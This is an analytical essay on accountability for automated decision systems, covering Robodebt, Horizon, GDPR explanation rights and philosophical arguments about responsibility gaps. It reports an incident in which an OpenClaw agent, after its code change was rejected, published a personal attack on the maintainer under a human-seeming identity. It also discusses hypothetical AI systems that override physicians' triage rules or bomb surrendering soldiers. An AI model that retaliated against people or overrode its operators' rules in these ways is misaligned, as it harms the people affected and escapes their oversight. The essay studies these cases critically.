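| Correction | Government stops raising debts from averages alone, November 2019 | High Court ruling, December 2019 |
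| Time between the two | 2 years 8 months | 6 years 5 months |
| First settlement | A$112 million in interest, besides A$751 million in repaid debts | £57.75 million, including legal costs |
| Later compensation | A$475 million for about 125,000 people | Over £1 billion for more than 7,300 people by June 2025 |

In both cases, the first settlement came before a public inquiry had established what happened, and it proved far too small. Legal and funding costs took most of the £57.75 million settlement. Australia's first settlement, agreed in 2020, would have left about half of the victims with less than A$100 each, according to InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025). Victims appealed against it in September 2024, based on the Royal Commission's findings.

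A federal judge approved the new A$475 million settlement on 23 June 2026. It brought the scheme's total cost to the government to more than A$2.4 billion, as SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports. Claimants are due to receive an average of A$3,800 each before the end of 2026. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes a bill to exempt the money from tax and from income tests for benefits. Parliament passed it in September 2026. Without the exemption, some people might have lost benefits by receiving compensation for money the government had wrongly taken from them.

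### Explaining an output and justifying its use

A technical explanation identifies what went into an output and how the system produced it, while a justification gives reasons for relying on that output to treat a particular person a certain way.

Robodebt divided a year's income by 26, a calculation that was easy to explain and check. But nobody could justify the resulting debts, because the law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, which an average doesn't show. Commissioner Catherine Holmes, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, wrote that officials had shown remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal.

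The Horizon case was nearly the reverse. The Post Office had an ordinary reason for recovering money that a subpostmaster had lost or stolen, but it couldn't reliably explain how Horizon had calculated a shortfall, so it didn't know whether that reason applied.

A forum needs both an explanation of the decision and a justification for it, and the explanation is useful mainly as evidence for or against the justification. A refused borrower might learn that a short employment history lowered their score. The bank would still have to say why employment history is a fair way to judge this borrower, how many reliable borrowers it is willing to turn away, and how it treats people who were out of work because of illness. A data scientist can help with these questions, but someone with authority over lending has to answer them.

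Lima and colleagues prefer transparent models, whose workings a person can follow, to black-box systems that explain each decision afterward. This is partly because designers control what those explanations reveal and could use them to shift responsibility. The preference seems right, but a transparent formula can still be a bad one, and Robodebt's formula stayed in use for years while the department ignored rulings against it.

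### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law with suitable safeguards allows it. In the first two cases, the person can insist on human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles require the organisation to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

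Organisations might escape these duties by splitting a decision between them. For example, a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only an outline, claiming that the weights were a trade secret and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, only the lender would have had a duty to explain how the score was calculated, and it did not have that information.

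In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court said more about what information people can expect. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

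The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. That helps someone whose data contains an error, but Lima and colleagues warn that this kind of explanation can make a refusal look like the applicant's own fault. It is also still a technical explanation rather than a justification, although understanding how a company reached a decision helps people argue against it. Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes slightly closer to requiring a justification. For many high-risk systems, it entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in a decision about them and of the main elements of that decision.

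These rights would have helped some of the victims more than others. People with a Robodebt letter could have demanded the method behind the figure, and a lawyer would quickly have seen the flaw. But Article 22 would have fitted Horizon poorly, because people at the Post Office decided whom to prosecute. A subpostmaster might cite the SCHUFA ruling to argue that Article 22 still applied because those people drew strongly on Horizon's figures, but that ruling concerned credit scores, and EU law has separate rules for data used in criminal proceedings. A right to an explanation also depends on someone enforcing it, and the Australian department had already shown that it could disregard a tribunal.

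In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. This would make it easier for companies to automate such decisions, but the proposal kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

### Whether some unaccountability is built in

Laws of this kind assume that better rules can make an organisation accountable. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues argue in *No One to Blame* (2026) that this is sometimes impossible. They use the term "constitutive AI unaccountability" for arrangements of people, systems and institutions in which nobody can be held to account.

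They began with 15 papers and then reanalysed interviews with 27 AI professionals, which they had collected for a broader project. The interviewees had six years of experience on average. Thirteen had technical jobs, seven were legal experts, and seven worked on the social side of AI. The analysis produced 20 themes in nine categories, which fall into three clusters.

- Structural: many people and companies share the work; the actor cannot be punished; rules are unclear, or the people building the system don't know about them.
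- Technological: nobody can understand or trace the output; the system is too fast for its overseers, or changes after they have checked it; the actor has no capacity for moral responsibility.
- Normative: people shift blame to others or to the machine; they describe AI as inevitable or too complex to govern; they put profit or speed first.

Some interviewees said that practitioners are often unaware of ethical guidelines and professional standards for their work, a theme that appeared in none of the papers. A forum will learn little by asking people why they ignored a standard if they had never heard of it. Twenty coded passages support the theme, but Nguyen and colleagues counted passages rather than people, and they recruited interviewees through LinkedIn and personal contacts. The study therefore shows that some practitioners see this problem, but not how common it is.

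Nguyen and colleagues turned the themes into 20 diagnostic questions and tried them on OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. It used a human-seeming identity, and nobody could identify the person running it for over a week. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

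The diagnosis found 17 of the 20 conditions, which is less damning than it sounds because some of the questions have the same answer for every piece of software. One is whether the system has the characteristics of a natural person who can bear accountability, and another is whether it can understand or learn from consequences; even a thermostat would fail both. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system.

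The paper's central claim is weaker than it first appears. The paper places the conditions on a scale. At one end are problems that organisations can solve with existing measures, such as saying who is responsible for what. Most conditions are in the middle and would need new rules or incentives. Only at the far end is accountability conceptually impossible, because software cannot experience punishment or remorse. The claim that no effort can succeed applies only to efforts that leave the arrangement as it is. That is true, but it leaves out changes to the arrangement that could make accountability possible.

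The far end of the scale matters only if the software itself is supposed to be answerable. One interviewee, a computer science professor, compared AI to a dog, saying that if it bites you, you sue the owner. You can do that even though the dog can't feel remorse.

Robodebt and Horizon fit the structural and normative clusters much better than the technological one. Several organisations were involved in each, and they put saving money or protecting a reputation ahead of checking whether the claims were true. Horizon was opaque to subpostmasters largely because the Post Office and Fujitsu kept the relevant records from them, and Robodebt was hardly opaque. The organisations could have answered in both cases without first solving a technical problem. Earlier complaints about the same software had failed, but the Royal Commission and the High Court got answers because they could compel people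 to produce documents and give evidence.

Nguyen and colleagues could reply that a Royal Commission changes the arrangement, as they say must happen. That would save the claim, but the obstacle would then be a lack of strong enough forums rather than anything peculiar to AI. More usefully, they observe that different obstacles block different forums. Commercial secrecy may stop a journalist but not a court that can order disclosure. A disclaimer of liability may block a lawsuit, but it wouldn't stop a journalist.

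Neither scandal involved software that learned or pursued goals of its own, so the two cases can't rule out that AI agents are harder to hold to account. The OpenClaw incident suggests they might be, because the person harmed may not know who operates the agent. Robodebt's victims knew which government had sent the letter, and subpostmasters knew who was prosecuting them. The maintainer had a published attack, a record of the rejected code and an audience willing to judge, but for over a week he had no operator to question.

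## Whether the conditions can all hold in highly autonomous systems

The organisations behind Robodebt and Horizon could have answered for their software, but *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, April 2026) argues that nobody could answer for some systems. It claims that once the AI agents in a feedback loop with people are autonomous enough, there is no legitimate way to divide responsibility for the results, and no amount of auditing or oversight can create one.

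The opening example is a hospital system that reallocates ventilators using its own forecasts, overriding the physicians' triage rules. A patient dies. The physicians didn't make the decision, and the developer couldn't have foreseen it. If the argument is right, such a hospital may be unable to meet the power and knowledge conditions, however careful its managers are. But the argument is a theorem, so its conclusion depends on its premises, several of which are doubtful.

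### The four axioms

The theorem is about shares of responsibility for a type of outcome, such as wrongly denying a patient a ventilator. Every person and AI agent in the system can have a share. In the formulas below, sᵢ is the share of member i, and cᵢ is the effect of that member's action on the probability of the outcome. The member's foresight, fᵢ, is how probable the outcome was given what the member did and knew at the time. Tibebu and Shemtaga require four things of a legitimate division:

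- Attributability: only members who had a causal effect on the outcome bear a share. If sᵢ > 0, then cᵢ > 0.
- Foreseeability Bound: no member's share exceeds that member's foresight. For every i, sᵢ ≤ fᵢ.
- Non-Vacuity: at least one share is more than trivial. For some i, sᵢ ≥ t, where t is a minimum above zero.
- Completeness: the shares add up to the whole. s₁ + s₂ + … = 1.

Non-Vacuity is meant to prevent responsibility from being divided so finely that no member bears much of it. For example, a hundred members with a share of 0.01 each could satisfy the other three axioms.

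### How the threshold follows

An AI agent's executive autonomy is the proportion of its actions that its human supervisor would not have approved. Its epistemic autonomy is the proportion of the information in its beliefs that is missing from the supervisor's beliefs. Its compound autonomy is the product of the two, which is meant to measure how much of its behaviour is both independent of people and hidden from them.

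The proof concerns a loop of n members, including at least one person and one AI agent, in which each member's output affects the next member. Let A be the compound autonomy of the least autonomous AI agent in the loop.

1. Some outcomes depend only on what the loop's members do. By Attributability, only those members can bear a share.
2. To foresee such an outcome, a member has to predict at least one of the AI agents. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that nobody's foresight can exceed 1 − A.
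3. By the Foreseeability Bound, no share can exceed 1 − A either, so the shares can total at most n(1 − A).
4. Completeness requires a total of 1. This is possible only if n(1 − A) ≥ 1, which means that A ≤ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is therefore 1 − 1/n. Above it, at least 1 − n(1 − A) of the responsibility is left over. The contradiction does not depend on Non-Vacuity.

Suppose one agent at the hospital forecasts survival and a second uses the forecasts to allocate ventilators. A physician reviews the allocations, and the forecasting agent adjusts to the physician's decisions. This loop has three members, so the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. If both agents have an executive autonomy of 0.9 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.8, their compound autonomy is 0.72, which is above the threshold. Each member, including the physician, can then bear at most 0.28 of the responsibility. Together they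 can bear at most 0.84, so no one bears the remaining 0.16.

Tibebu and Shemtaga chose milder figures for their own hospital example, which comes to 0.175, far below the threshold. Their financial trading example reaches 0.621, and raising it to 0.700 would leave a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. If people review an AI system's output and the system doesn't adapt to their responses, there is no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga say responsibility can then always be divided, however autonomous the system is.

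### A one-in-six chance of death

The Foreseeability Bound has strange results even when no AI is involved. Suppose someone puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at another person and pulls the trigger, and the victim dies. The shooter foresaw the death with a probability of one in six, so the axiom limits the shooter's share of responsibility to about 0.17. Nobody else did anything, so about 0.83 of the responsibility is assigned to no one, even though the shooter seems fully responsible.

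This also casts doubt on the claim that responsibility can always be divided below the threshold. The proof assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1, which is not true of the shooter. Tibebu and Shemtaga take this assumption from a legal test of causation, but that test shows what caused a death, not how likely the death looked beforehand.

In *Russian roulette*, Alexander Pruss (2015) doubts that even the wrongness of the act shrinks in proportion to the risk. He imagines a revolver with 6,000 chambers and finds it hard to believe that using it is only a thousandth as bad as using an ordinary one. He suggests that the wrongness is a large fixed amount plus an amount that rises with the probability of death. But he thinks roulette is special because the risk is the point of the game. A hospital only tolerates the risk that its software will make mistakes, so a defender of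 the axiom might reply that the shooter's intentions explain our reaction to the revolver.

The law doesn't always require such an intention. In *People v. Guetis* (1993), the New York Appellate Division upheld a murder conviction for recklessly causing a death in "a kind of" Russian roulette, though it reduced the minimum sentence from eight years to five. The defendant had loaded one bullet and pulled the trigger twice. The conviction was for murder even though, with six chambers, the chance of firing the bullet would have been a third at most.

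The axiom's sources give it little support. One is the idea in tort law that liability should match the probability that the defendant caused the harm. This helps when the cause is uncertain, such as when a factory's fumes may or may not have made someone ill, but in the roulette game the cause of the victim's death is certain. The other source is Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, but Vallentyne (2010), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, says that the idea of partial responsibility for an outcome needs further development and suggests that even their theory leaves it largely unaddressed.

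Beckers offers a more plausible test for whether someone is responsible at all. Someone who causes an outcome is responsible for it if they believed that acting differently would have made it less likely. Raising the probability of death from zero to one in six is enough. However, he also proposes measuring how responsible people are by how much they raised the probability of the outcome and of causing it themselves. On this measure, the shooter gets only a sixth of the score for a certain killing, which is the same difficulty as before.

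### Whether the shares have to add up to one

Under completeness, responsibility is a fixed total, so a larger share for one person leaves less for everyone else. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman objected in 1985 that other people's involvement doesn't by itself reduce anyone's responsibility. If two officials approve a wrongful suspension when one approval would have sufficed, each seems as responsible as a sole approver would be.

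The case where both approvals are necessary is less clear. Each official may be less responsible because each supplied only part of what the suspension needed. But the first official would have supplied the same part if a glitch had produced the second approval. Their responsibility would therefore depend on the size of their own contribution, not on whether someone else was also responsible.

Tibebu and Shemtaga base Completeness partly on the legal scholar Richard Wright's test of causation. But Wright was one of the lawyers who submitted a brief to the US Supreme Court that takes the opposite view, *Brief of Amici Curiae of American Law Professors in Support of Respondents* (Rothstein 2002). In one of its examples, four people independently each put one drop of poison in someone's coffee, and three drops are enough to kill. The brief counts each of them as fully responsible for the death.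 With only three poisoners, every drop would have been necessary, and it is hard to see why a fourth should make the others less responsible. The brief warns that victims would otherwise face a "tortfest", in which each additional wrongdoer reduces what the others owe.

According to the brief, percentages make sense only for comparing wrongdoers, which helps them decide how much each should pay. The payments can't add up to more than the victim lost, but each person can still be fully responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga also cite the rule that makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. That rule seems to weaken their argument, because if three people are each fully responsible, their shares add up to 3.

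The brief was written for one side of a lawsuit, and lawyers disagree about whether it is fair to make one wrongdoer pay for everything. *Drifting Towards Proportionate Liability* describes the debate as heated, contradictory and far from consensus. That debate is about who should bear the cost, for instance when one of the wrongdoers can't pay. The pensioner in New Zealand instead wants a reason for the suspension, which two people can each give in full.

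### Who can hold a share

A system can satisfy all four axioms without any responsible human, because the axioms allow software to hold shares of responsibility. If the two hospital agents had a compound autonomy of 0.5, each member's share could be as high as 0.5. Each agent's share could then be 0.5 and the physician's zero.

One could repair this by giving shares only to people, in which case the same algebra gives a threshold of 1 − 1/h, where h is the number of humans in the loop. With a single physician, the threshold is zero, so that physician couldn't bear the whole responsibility even if the agents had a compound autonomy of 0.01. It seems more likely that the premises are flawed than that every such physician is in an impossible position.

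The length of the loop also has an odd effect. The table keeps compound autonomy at 0.72 and changes only the number of members.

| Members | Threshold | Most the shares can total | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.12 | None |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.80 | None |

In practice, extra contributors usually worsen Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, but under the model the hospital could apparently solve its problem by adding a clerk who had some effect on the outcome and a foresight of at least 0.16. The model leaves out the practical difficulty because it treats everyone's influence and foresight as already known. Non-Vacuity somewhat limits how thinly responsibility can spread, but an AI agent's share can satisfy it.

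More seriously, the model leaves out the people who set up the loop. The first step of the proof requires an outcome that nobody outside the loop can affect. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue in their appendix that such outcomes always exist, because an outsider's action doesn't change the equations that describe how the members respond to one another. But such an action can change what the members respond to, for example if a manager tells the allocation agent to favour younger patients. The model also takes as given how the agent responds, which the developer who trained it helped to determine.

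Adding one of these people could be enough. If the hospital's tests had shown a 16% chance of this kind of error, the executive who approved the system anyway could take all the leftover responsibility without breaking the Foreseeability Bound.

### Outcomes that are likely anyway

The second step of the proof, from autonomy to foresight, contains a mistake. This step uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that a member's knowledge can remove at most a fraction 1 − A of the uncertainty about the outcome, and infer that the member can't assign the outcome a probability above 1 − A. The inference fails because people can know that an outcome is likely without having any special information about it.

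For example, suppose ventilators are so scarce that the system has a 90% chance of wrongly denying one to somebody this week. A physician who knows nothing about the agents' beliefs can still foresee this with a probability of 0.9. But if the agents' compound autonomy were 1, the proof would imply that the physician's foresight is zero.

The appendix avoids the mistake with a formula that caps a member's foresight at the outcome's ordinary probability plus an amount that depends on the member's information. The main proof omits the ordinary probability. If it is restored, each of the three members could have a foresight of 0.9, and the total of 2.7 would be more than enough to assign all the responsibility. For a loop of n members, the corrected argument can produce a contradiction only if the outcome's ordinary probability is below 1/n.

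Rare outcomes are still a problem. If an outcome's ordinary probability is 2% and nobody in a loop of three people knows anything more, their shares can total at most 0.06. But this is the roulette problem again, and it would be the same with three people and no software.

The same step has another gap. Epistemic autonomy measures how little an agent's beliefs have in common with its human supervisor's, but the proof applies the figure to every other member of the loop. If the two hospital agents were copies of the same model, they might predict each other much better than the physician could predict either. In that case, no responsibility might be left over, but only because more of it could be assigned to the software.

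### What 3,000 simulated systems show

Tibebu and Shemtaga generated 3,000 random systems, each with five people and five AI agents, and varied how densely the members were connected. Every system above the threshold that contained a loop of people and agents had some responsibility left over, and none below it did.

The program calculates the leftover as 1 − n(1 − A), which is above zero exactly when A is above 1 − 1/n, so the result could hardly have been different. The simulation confirms that the code does the algebra correctly. It doesn't simulate what anyone could foresee, so it couldn't have revealed the mistake in the second step. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the experiments test only whether the model is internally consistent, and that testing it against real systems would require measuring how autonomous those systems are.

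Measuring autonomy may be difficult. If each figure in the hospital example could be off by 0.05, the compound autonomy could be anywhere from about 0.64 to 0.81, a range that includes the threshold. Another suggestion is to estimate executive autonomy from records of what people approved and rejected. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, which would suggest an executive autonomy of about 0.03. Compound autonomy can't be higher than that, so the agent would fall far below even the lowest threshold, 0.5. But people often approve dangerous commands too, as Anthropic's testers did, so this method would make an agent seem less autonomous the more carelessly people supervised it.

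### What survives

The last two steps of the proof are correct. Anyone who wants shares that never exceed foresight and always add up to one has to accept that some responsibility will be left over for some outcomes. Tibebu and Shemtaga offer three options: limit the agents' autonomy, leave some responsibility unassigned, or give someone a larger share than their influence and foresight justify.

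It may be acceptable to leave some responsibility unassigned. If the shares have to cover only a fraction g of the responsibility, the threshold becomes 1 − g/n. With g at 0.8, the threshold for a loop of three rises to about 0.733, and the hospital example passes. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci could accept this, since they regard some culpability gaps as tolerable. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility also disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. A hospital that can answer as an organisation, as List and Pettit think some groups can, might then answer for what happened in the loop.

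They are also right that an audit afterwards can't give people foresight they lacked at the time. Explanations beforehand can help, although in the model they do so by reducing the agents' epistemic autonomy. Suppose the physician could see the survival forecasts and some of the reasons for them, and this lowered both agents' epistemic autonomy from 0.8 to 0.7. Their compound autonomy would fall to 0.63, and under the model no responsibility would be left over. Tibebu and Shemtaga also suggest preventing agents from adapting to their reviewers within the same round of decisions. That is sensible even if the theorem fails, because a system that changes in response to its reviewer is harder to predict.

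The theorem doesn't show that the four conditions conflict. They require people who could have changed the outcome and foreseen that type of harm, but they don't require a high probability or limit how many people can be fully responsible. These people can also be outside the loop. The knowledge condition would still fail if nobody could have foreseen the type of harm.

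## Why the conditions might be a minimum, and the case against

If the four conditions can hold together, an organisation that fails one of them has usually had some choice about it. It may have decided that proper records cost too much, or that a person able to stop the system would slow it down. The system may still do a great deal of good, and then someone has to decide whether to use it anyway. People who call the conditions a minimum could mean three different things:

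- An absolute veto: if a condition fails, nobody may use the system, whatever its benefits.
- A high-stakes veto: the same rule, but only for systems that can cost people their lives, liberty, income or rights.
- A weighty factor: a failed condition counts heavily against the system, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Strictly speaking, this isn't a minimum at all.

The table applies each reading to three imagined systems for which nobody answers.

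| Reading | A spam filter | Software that suspends benefits | Automated cars that cut yearly deaths from 100 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute veto | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| High-stakes veto | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Weighty factor | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed |

The two vetoes give different results only for the spam filter. Limiting the veto to high stakes doesn't change the result for the cars, because the systems that could save the most lives can also kill people.

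Official statements tend to read as if no benefit could justify using a system for which no human is responsible. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in November 2021, asks them to ensure that it is always possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system to a physical person or an existing legal entity. It adds that an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". It is a little softer on life and death decisions, which it says people should not cede to AI "as a rule". The Recommendation isn't binding, and it doesn't settle what a government should do about a system that saves lives but has nobody to answer for it.

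### What people owe to those they kill

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but they don't justify the killing. The argument runs:

1. A way of fighting is just only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
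2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills, nobody can.
3. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

The first premise rests mainly on respect. Sparrow thinks that we owe our enemies at least that someone accepts responsibility for killing them, and that if no one does, we treat them like vermin. Their relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were.

Sparrow supports the second premise by considering each candidate for responsibility. The programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, and they can't predict what it will do once it has learned from experience. The commander sent the weapon out but didn't control its choice of targets. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but aren't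 mature enough to be responsible themselves.

Sparrow's argument supports a veto in one high-stakes case, killing, and applies to types of weapon rather than to each death. He accepts that accidents in war sometimes leave nobody responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues against the first premise. Königs thinks that if we had to choose between expressing respect and saving one person's life, we should obviously save the life. There are also other ways to show respect, such as building monuments, holding a minute's silence, or using whichever weapon kills the fewest civilians. And if only convention makes people regard a death for which no one is responsible as an insult, they could change the convention.

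The point about saving a life seems right, and it counts against any veto that rests on respect alone. But a widow can't learn from a monument why her husband died. Königs deals with responsibility as deserving blame or praise, while the relatives have a claim to an answer. Da Silva (2024) argues similarly in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* that gaps in answerability may remain even if gaps in blame turn out to be illusory.

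Champagne objects in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is largely about what "gap" means. Königs says that if it means a problematic absence of responsibility, the claim would be that such gaps don't exist.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the second premise using Sparrow's own comparison. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. Simpson and Müller argue that the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and the adult lieutenants who took part are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Someone who gives a task to a person nearly competent to do it isn't excused from responsibility, and neither is someone who hands a learner the car keys and stays at home.

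Simpson and Müller do accept a narrower gap, which they explain using a tolerance level, or how reliable a system has to be. Suppose engineers build a bridge to the proper standard, and it collapses in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years. A stronger bridge would have taken money that could do more good elsewhere, so nobody is to blame for the deaths. Similarly, a malaria drug may cause hallucinations in one patient in a thousand and still be worth selling. They hold that the company is responsible for this harm and may owe compensation, but isn't blameworthy.

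Patients can ask the drug company why it accepted that rate, just as customers can ask about the known miss rate of an automated check. So the person condition can still be met when a death is nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller also say public authorities must set tolerance levels, test the machines and license them, so their defence of killer robots depends on many people who can answer.

### People as the authors of what they do

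Digital humanism is a movement, mostly of European academics, that wants technology to serve human values. In *Digital Humanism*, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022) contrast it with what they call "Silicon Valley ideology", the hope that software engineers can build a digital paradise. In 2019, 31 academics drafted the *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism*. Its plain-language version states that humans must remain responsible for decisions that seriously affect human rights, with automated systems only providing support.

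Staudacher, in *Digital humanism*, sets out the philosophy behind this, which draws on Nida-Rümelin's work. People are the authors of their lives because they can weigh reasons and act on them. A machine can pursue a goal efficiently but can't question whether the goal is worth pursuing. As an argument for the person condition, this becomes:

1. Only a being that can weigh reasons and question its goals can be responsible.
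2. Present AI systems can't do this.
3. So responsibility for what they do stays with people.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. If machines can't be responsible, a person might be, but it may also be that nobody is, as Sparrow fears. The argument needs a further premise, that what a tool does counts as the action of whoever set it to work. This is easy to accept for a hammer. For an AI agent, it is more plausible if what we attribute to the person is the decision to use the agent and the limits on it, rather than every action the agent takes.

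With that premise added, the argument shows who should answer, but it doesn't yet justify forbidding anything. Staudacher goes further, holding that AI alone must never make ethically relevant decisions. One of Staudacher's reasons is that algorithms don't really decide, because their rules fix the outcome in advance. This is weak, since a conscientious judge may also be predictable. Another is that software which optimises consequences treats people's lives as quantities to trade against each other, which is incompatible with human dignity. This would support a high-stakes veto, but the objection is to the method of deciding, so a company could fully explain how its software trades lives and still, in Staudacher's view, violate human dignity.

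Buongiorno and Chiaramonte (2024), in *Do we really need a "Digital Humanism"?*, criticise digital humanism from a posthumanist position, which rejects a sharp line between people and things. They object that the movement treats humanity as a uniform group with universal values and places humans above machines and the rest of nature. They draw on the sociologist Bruno Latour, who discussed whether guns kill or people do. Latour thought that holding a gun changes both the person and the gun, so the two should be examined together.

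Buongiorno and Chiaramonte conclude that responsibility should be shared across such combinations. They follow the lawyers Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner, who distinguish three risks. A machine may make an unpredictable decision alone, its work may be inseparable from that of its human partner, or many connected algorithms may produce a result that nobody can trace. In these cases, pretending that a human made the decision can be unjust to that human. Exempting faulty software from liability would also be a mistake, because it would distort the incentives of operators, producers and programmers and might leave victims with nothing. One proposal, from a European Parliament report, was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that have to compensate people for damage.

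The worry about injustice is a good one, and the moral crumple zone is an example, but it mainly counts against blaming the nearest human. An electronic person with an insurance policy could pay a victim without being able to explain why anyone had relied on it. Latour's view seems to fit the person condition better, since he thought purposeful action belongs to institutions rather than to objects or individual humans. An institution can answer questions, so we can accept that people and machines produced a result together without asking the machine to justify it.

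Prem (2024), a participant in the digital humanism movement, takes a more conciliatory view in *Principles of digital humanism*. Critics have long described humanism as male, white, colonial and indifferent to animals and the environment. Prem thinks digital humanism can accept these criticisms, and even classes it as a kind of critical posthumanism, while keeping the principle that humans and machines are fundamentally different. The person condition needs only that principle, and doesn't require people to be more valuable than everything else in nature.

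### When it might be better not to be the author

Danaher (2022) raises a different doubt about authorship in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. Some choices are tragic because every option seriously wrongs someone. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may face such a choice. People can deceive themselves that there was a right answer, hand the choice to somebody else, or make it themselves and live with the psychological consequences. Danaher argues that machines reduce the drawbacks of handing over such a choice, but only if we accept that the resulting responsibility gap can be a good thing.

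Sparing the doctor does seem humane, but the family of the patient who died might still ask why the hospital let software choose, what the software took into account, and why there was only one ventilator. A hospital board could answer these questions without anyone having to feel that they had picked which patient should die. So an organisation can be answerable even where the gap that Danaher welcomes exists. Danaher might reply that the board members would carry the burden instead. They would carry some of it, but they would be choosing a policy months earlier, without knowing either patient.

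Calling choices tragic too readily is also dangerous. If the doctor faced an impossible choice partly because the hospital had decided not to buy a second ventilator, somebody ought to explain that ordinary budget decision.

### Power that people can question

Another argument starts with the person on the receiving end:

1. Power over people is legitimate only if someone can justify it to them.
2. Organisations use automated systems to exercise power over people.
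3. Only people, or organisations made up of them, can give a justification, listen to an objection and change their minds.
4. So the use of an automated system to exercise power is legitimate only if some person or organisation answers for it.

Staudacher draws on a similar idea in German constitutional law, that the state must justify any interference with fundamental rights. The argument is attractive because it explains why blame isn't the main issue. A pensioner whose payment stops may not care whether anyone is at fault, but she has to live with the decision and may have a good objection to it.

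A critic could say that a policy only needs to be justifiable. If there are excellent reasons for a speed limit, it seems legitimate even if nobody at the town hall remembers them. Simpson and Müller's defence of killer robots relies on a similar test. People who impose a risk must be able to defend it with reasons that each affected person could accept, but they don't have to actually give those people the reasons.

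This works when the reasons are obvious. It is much less convincing when an organisation judges its own reasons to be good, as Australia's government did with Robodebt. The people affected may know something the organisation doesn't, and if nobody has to listen to them, a justification can look sound only because no one has tested it.

The argument supports a high-stakes veto, especially for governments and others whose decisions people can't escape. Someone who dislikes a music app's recommendations can delete the app, so there is little power to justify. The argument is weaker for systems that mainly protect people. An automatic brake affects pedestrians, but it doesn't have power over them as a benefits office does over claimants.

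### Whether having to answer makes people behave better

The last two arguments are about consequences. One is that people take more care when they expect to explain themselves, so removing that expectation will lead to more harm. Sparrow also makes a version of this argument. He warns that if nobody can identify those responsible for war crimes, nobody can prosecute them, and that this will have disastrous effects on how people fight.

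*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides some relevant evidence. In its first study, 597 people in the United States watched ten rolls of a die on a screen. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on. Reporting the rolls honestly earned 35 cents in total, but reporting ten sixes earned 60. One group reported the rolls themselves, and three other groups had a simple program report for them. In a second study, with 801 people, participants in the three program groups could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. People who delegated were about as honest in the second study as in the first.

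| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of examples, from honest to dishonest | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

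Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort people feel about cheating. A participant who writes "if the die shows one, report six" has plainly told the program to lie, while one who turns a dial towards profit can pretend not to have done so.

The size of the last drop partly reflects how the researchers counted. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so someone who picked at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. The main results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead. A bigger limitation for the argument about answering is that the conditions didn't differ in whether anyone would ask participants to explain themselves. People who reported their own rolls were nearly all honest anyway. The experiments therefore show what happens when people can hide their intentions, perhaps even from themselves,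 and suggest only indirectly that having to answer to a forum would help.

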